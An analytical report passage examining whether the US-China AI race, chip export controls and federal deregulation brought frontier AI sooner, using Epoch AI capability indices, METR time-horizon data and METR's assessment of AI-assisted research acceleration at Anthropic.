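The fight over state laws had more to do with business costs and dislike of regulation than with the race with China. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The group claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on the group's assumptions, and the argument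 would apply equally if China had no AI industry. Many of the 99 senators who voted to let states regulate AI also wanted to beat China, so the race was not enough on its own to win their support for overriding state laws.

The race with China probably explains most of the chip controls, some of the help for data centres and little of the repeal. Its influence on the state-law campaign is harder to judge. The race may have mattered most by giving companies a patriotic reason to ask for what they already wanted. In May 2023, Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the government license powerful AI models. Two years later, at Cruz's hearing, he said requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

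### What the policies did to the frontier

These policies could bring advanced AI sooner by adding chips or power, removing delays, preventing new rules, or making investors more confident.

| Measure | How it could change the speed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls from 2022 | More chips left for American developers, less pressure from China | Chinese developers have much less computing power |
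| National Security Memorandum, 2024 | Quicker permits, more experts, some testing | Testing was voluntary, and Trump took office three months later |
| Repeal of Executive Order 14110 | Less delay | Companies had to report but needed no approval |
| Order 14179, Vance's speech and the Action Plan | Investor confidence, quicker permits, fewer new rules | Capital spending grew about as fast before as after |
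| Campaign against state laws | Fewer new rules | One bill probably stopped, others passed |
| H20 and H200 sales | Fewer chips for Americans, more pressure from China | No approved H200-class chips had shipped by May 2026 |

The repeal of Biden's order saved developers very little time. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making companies report every quarter, and it estimated that this would take about 5,000 hours a year across all companies. That is full-time work for two or three people. Companies could have continued training models while those people filled in the forms. The rule never took effect, so the repeal saved even less time than that.

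Investors don't seem to have waited for deregulation either. The four big technology companies' capital spending grew about as fast in 2024, when Biden's order was in force, as in 2025, after Trump had revoked it. The day after his inauguration, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. But the money was private, and the companies had begun planning earlier. The tax bill from which the Senate removed the moratorium may have done more to increase investment. It let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they bought it, which left them more cash to spend on AI.

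Chip policy involves larger quantities, but it could bring advanced AI either sooner or later. Suppose all 880,000 approved chips had been H200s, which have about the same processing power as H100s. They would have equalled about 14% of the computing power that the five leading American developers had at the end of 2025. If those developers had received the chips instead of China, they would have gained about five weeks, according to the head-start formula. This estimate is high, because the developers' stock has grown since 2025 and other customers would have taken some of the chips.

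The same chips would have made a far bigger difference in China. If Chinese developers had a sixteenth as much computing power as American ones, 880,000 H200s could have more than tripled their supply. If each doubling of computing power closes the gap with the frontier by a little over three months, this would have brought them at least five months closer. American companies might then have hurried more or, as in the earlier example of a fast follower, invested less. Export controls leave more chips for American companies but may also give them less reason to hurry, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

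Some of Trump's policies could slow even American companies. After Shenzhen he said he would not let them build data centres abroad. If he enforced that while voters at home opposed new ones, companies could run short of places to build.

Preventing future rules could affect the pace of AI development more than repealing old ones. Anthropic, as described earlier, wants every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research on its successors. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, and a developer builds two a year. During a 90-day wait, the developer would continue at the old speed and lose about 15 days of progress. Two waits a year would lose it about a month, slowing its progress by about 8% for as long as the rule lasted. The total loss would soon exceed any time companies saved by no longer filing the reports Biden required.

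It is doubtful that the race has prevented such a rule. Congress passed no general AI law in 2023 or 2024 either, when Democrats controlled the White House and the Senate. The Utah bill would have required published plans and incident reports, which wouldn't have slowed anyone much. California's SB 1047 was the only bill that came close to letting a state stop a dangerous release, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024.

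The new Congress will be a better test. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The new version of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. That is still mostly a reporting duty, but an advocacy group of business leaders is asking for more, including government authority to halt deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. If a majority in Congress wants this authority but gives it up for fear of China, the race will have removed a much larger obstacle than any Trump repealed in 2025.

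## Whether AI progress sped up after ChatGPT, and why

If rivalry brings advanced AI sooner, the effects of the race that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should be visible in the data. Companies should first have bought chips and hired people faster. Their models should have started improving faster a year or two later, once the new data centres were running and the new staff had learned their jobs.

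Spending followed roughly that schedule. The four big technology companies' capital spending hardly changed in 2023, then rose by 62% in 2024. But the effect on the models could easily be too small to detect. By the earlier estimate, the spending due to rivalry brings frontier AI forward by six weeks to four months. Epoch AI finds that the leading score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lead of that length would be worth 2 to 5 points. The uncertainty in a single model's score is at least as large, with a 90% range about 5 or 6 points wide for recent models and 9 points wide for GPT-4.

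A change in the growth rate would be easier to detect, because the gap from the old trend keeps widening. Progress on this index has tended to follow a straight line while the inputs behind it multiplied every year. The line would become steeper and stay steeper only if the inputs multiplied faster or developers found a better way to use them.

### Training runs kept growing at the old rate

The computing power used to train leading models was already growing very fast before ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for individual models, and the growth rates are calculated from them.

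| Model | Date | Operations used in training | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.5-fold since GPT-3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3.9-fold since GPT-4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.6-fold since GPT-4 |

GPT-4 belongs to the period before the race, because OpenAI already had a version of it in August 2022. Growth since GPT-4 looks slightly slower, even if measured up to Grok 4, by far the largest of these runs. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 alone allows for growth of 3.2- to 5.9-fold a year before GPT-4 and 2.9- to 5.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. The estimates are too rough to rule out a modest change in either direction, but they show no sign of a jump.

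Final training runs also use only a small part of developers' research computing. Spending on experiments may well have grown faster after ChatGPT, but no good data series on it starts before 2022.

The race may have mattered a lot even if it only kept the old trend going. Suppose the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. The cost of the largest run must then rise 3.2-fold a year. If it starts at $100 million, it reaches $3.3 billion after three years and $34 billion after five. A research lab can get $100 million from a single patron, but $34 billion requires enormous revenue or investors who expect it.

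If the budget for the largest training run had grown only 1.5-fold a year without rivals, the run's computing power would have grown 2.1-fold a year. After three years, the largest run would have been a tenth as big as the real one, a size the real world would have reached a year and a half earlier. A chart of the real world would still show a straight line, because rivalry would only have kept the line from flattening.

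Revenue or a belief in scaling could also have kept the trend steady, so the data on training are compatible with rivalry having had a large effect or none.

### A bend in the capabilities index

Progress in AI capabilities seems to have sped up. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score on its capabilities index at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet, and 8 April 2024 fit the data best. The leading score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

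When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the later rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one in 90% of cases, and the change in rate came between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines scored better than one in 80 to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the added complexity.

April 2024 is 16 months after ChatGPT, which fits well with the view that the race sped up progress, but the individual scores fit less well. The top public score rose by less than a point in the first year of the race, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. During that year, Google and Anthropic were catching up with GPT-4, chips were scarce, and companies were turning language models into products. This is roughly what we would expect if competition mostly redirects effort.

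By contrast, progress was fast in the year before ChatGPT could have affected any model. In January 2022 the top-scoring model was Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, at 110. GPT-4 scored almost 16 points more less than 14 months later, a rate of about 14 points a year. That's close to the rate since April 2024, so progress may have stalled after GPT-4 and then recovered, rather than sped up. But the early scores are too uncertain to conclude much from. The range for Megatron-Turing NLG is wide, from 94 to 127, because few of the index's benchmarks cover models that old.

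### Eight curves and four measures

A few months later, Epoch AI looked for acceleration again, with more measures and more types of curve. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

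A flexible curve will fit old data well, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted it to only the early models, measured how far off its predictions were for models from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor across those three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study couldn't establish a precise rate.

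WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, as a single straight line predicted it best. This may be because developers haven't focused their recent training on the kind of work it tests, in which models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Progress may also have sped up without the data showing it, since the series includes only about a year of models from before reasoning models.

The three measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, the easiest targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. AI progress may therefore have sped up a good deal in these fields and much less in work where answers are hard to check. Broader progress is needed to support the claim that competition brought "advanced AI" sooner, and there is little evidence that it has sped up.

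Competition could also make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't, because records fall more often if companies release models more often. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways and got the same broad result each time. One of those ways fills in the days between record-setting models to avoid this problem. Shorter waits before release can't explain most of the acceleration either. In the earlier comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5, they made the pace look at most a fifth faster than it was, while the index sped up by 85%.

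### The bend and the first reasoning models

Reasoning models could still be the cause of the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, even though OpenAI didn't preview o1 until September. The date depends on Epoch AI's requirement that the lines fitted before and after the speed-up meet. If the frontier jumped in September and then climbed more steeply, those lines would meet before the jump.

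Epoch AI's newer analysis tracks reasoning models separately from other models. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and other models 6. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February. A jump in September would therefore look like a bend in the first months of the year, so dating the speedup to April is not evidence that something else started it before o1.

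The same two lines give a rough estimate of how far reasoning models moved the frontier ahead. Epoch AI's line for other models stops in February 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out. At the same slope, it would have reached about 144 points by June 2026. The reasoning line reached that level in late February 2025. On these figures, reasoning models had put the frontier some 15 months ahead of the old trend by the middle of 2026, and the gap was still growing. That estimate is probably too high, because developers could presumably have beaten the old trend if they had put all their effort into non-reasoning models.

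That is still far more than the six weeks to four months from extra spending, so how much rivalry sped up AI depends heavily on whether it led to reasoning models sooner.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, shows a similar change. METR first estimated that it doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A correction in March lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time by others are mostly close to four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

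Some of this change came from revisions to the test. In January, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. This lowered its estimate of GPT-4's time horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised its estimate of GPT-5's from 137 minutes to 214. The doubling time between those two models fell from 187 days to 148, though neither model had changed. Using METR's older figures, Epoch AI had found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024.

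People also disagree about whether the faster pace can last. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of developers' computing budgets. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training budget to 50% increases the computing power for it 50-fold, on top of any growth in the whole budget. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the budget itself.

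On this view, the acceleration is a long but temporary boost, not a lasting change in the growth rate. American developers reportedly now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, so the boost should be running out. But in June 2026 the capabilities index was still following its straight-line trend, with no visible slowdown. METR's own series can't show whether the boost is fading, because its tasks are too short to measure the newest models reliably.

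### Where reasoning models came from

OpenAI was working on the ideas behind o1 before ChatGPT. In October 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a model write many solutions to each school math problem and trained a second model to pick the best one. This helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger. In January 2022, Google researchers showed that large language models solve more problems when they write out the steps.

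In 2025, TechCrunch reported that Hunter Lightman, a member of the o1 team, was already teaching OpenAI's models to solve competition mathematics when his colleagues launched ChatGPT. Lightman told TechCrunch that research at OpenAI works from the bottom up, and that the company backed o1 once the researchers had evidence to show. Former employees said that OpenAI could prioritize o1 because the company cared more about building the smartest possible model than about products.

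Nobody in these accounts describes o1 as a response to Google. The accounts may understate competitive pressure, since people who made a discovery tend to remember curiosity better than pressure, and OpenAI had told its staff for years that it needed to lead. But the line of research began at least a year before the race, which is strong evidence that the race didn't prompt it.

The race could still have sped up the work. After ChatGPT, OpenAI had far more money and could attract people such as Noam Brown, who had built poker and Diplomacy programs at Meta. He joined in July 2023 and said he would try to generalize the reasoning methods from those games. Meta lost a strong researcher, but OpenAI was where he could do the most with his ideas.

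It's less clear that the first reasoning models needed the new data centres. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points more than V3, the model it started from, in Epoch AI's table. That is about a year's progress at the older, slower rate. By Epoch AI's estimate, the additional training took less than a fifth of the computing power used to train V3, and DeepSeek's own cost figures imply even less. Training V3 took about a sixth as much computing power as training GPT-4. A well-funded lab could have afforded to train both V3 and R1 in 2022 if it had known what to do. It would also have needed to pay for failed experiments, which probably cost much more.

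So the jump in 2024 looks more like the result of an idea than of the spending boom. The boom did contribute to the steep climb since then, because it paid for the chips that let companies use much more computing power for reinforcement learning.

It seems more plausible that rivalry accounts for a few of the 15 months than for a year, but this is a guess about research that companies did in secret. The answer depends on when someone would have built a reasoning model without the race. If OpenAI would have built one on the same date anyway, rivalry accounts for none of the 15 months, and if it would have taken six months longer and everything else had followed at the same pace, rivalry accounts for six. Rivalry accounts for all 15 only if no developer would otherwise have had a reasoning model by June 2026, which is hard to believe because OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were all working on parts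 of the method by early 2024.

### Inside Anthropic

The most recent evidence of acceleration is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

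METR found that Anthropic's progress since October 2025, measured on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less sure than this interval suggests, and wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

The result depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that the index again measures tasks whose results are easy to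 check.

The answer also depends on unreleased models. METR's data included three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model with no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that reading out. The acceleration at Anthropic may be missing from Epoch AI's chart because these models weren't public. The chart's public frontier was still following its earlier trend in June.

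METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with research accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant, and in informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

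Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic cut evidence from the report. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The figure is therefore an informed guess by people with unusual access, as they acknowledge.

### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become faster has a good reason to buy more chips for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

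rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI triples the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast, but it becomes three times as fast if the company also triples its computing power for research. After counting this growth in computing power, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

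This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training, because a company can run far more experiments while its final training runs grow no faster than before. Some of the disagreement is also about what deserves the credit, because faster researchers make the extra experiments worth paying for.

The distinction matters for rivalry because money can buy experiments. The formula implies that the fivefold rise in Anthropic's yearly spending on research computing would alone double the rate of progress. But research computing had been growing quickly for years while the pace of progress stayed steady, presumably because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Only growth beyond the earlier trend should count towards an acceleration, and it's unclear how much of that there was.

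### What is left for rivalry

Anthropic's pace rose by 0.9. If METR is right, AI's help explains about 0.7 of that and everything else explains about 0.2. Any effect of rivalry is part of that 0.2, along with the effects of better methods, new staff and revenue. If Tadepalli is right, everything else explains more than 0.45, much of it computing power, which Anthropic bought with money from customers and investors. Some of those investors were certainly betting on a race, but others may have invested just because the company's revenue was growing fast.

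A company without rivals would also use a model that made its researchers faster, though perhaps with more checks and less hurry. Competition could still have made that help available earlier, by bringing forward the first models good enough to provide it. If those models came three months sooner, every later stage would too, for the same reason that self-improvement wouldn't by itself lengthen a country's lead. The gain would grow beyond three months only if competition also sped up progress at a given level of ability, for example by funding more experiments at each stage.

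Competition also poorly explains when Anthropic's acceleration began. It started around October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT, and no new rival or sudden scare accounts for that date. Google's Gemini 3 Pro alarmed OpenAI in November 2025, but it launched a few weeks after the acceleration began, so it can't have caused Anthropic's pace of research to double. The arrival of models that could do useful engineering work fits the date much better.

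### The missing comparison

The release of ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry on AI progress, because every developer learned of the new rival and of the demand for chatbots at the same time. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare when two groups of developers first reached a given capability. Both groups would need the same chips, knowledge and prospective customers, but only one could have rivals to fear.

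Chinese developers can't serve as a comparison group without a race, because they compete fiercely with one another, have far fewer chips and learn from American models. The years before 2022 can't serve as the comparison either, because the technology was very different and Microsoft's chief technology officer already saw OpenAI as racing Google in 2019.

The next best thing would be each company's own records from about 2021 on: when each model finished training, what it could do then, how much computing power went into experiments, and what managers said when they changed a budget or a deadline. These would at least show whether Google's research sped up in 2023 or only its releases did, and whether the o1 team got more chips because of a competitor. The companies have most of this information, and Anthropic's data for METR even included an unreleased model from 2022. But competition gives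 every company a reason to keep such records private, because rivals would especially want to know what made its research go faster.
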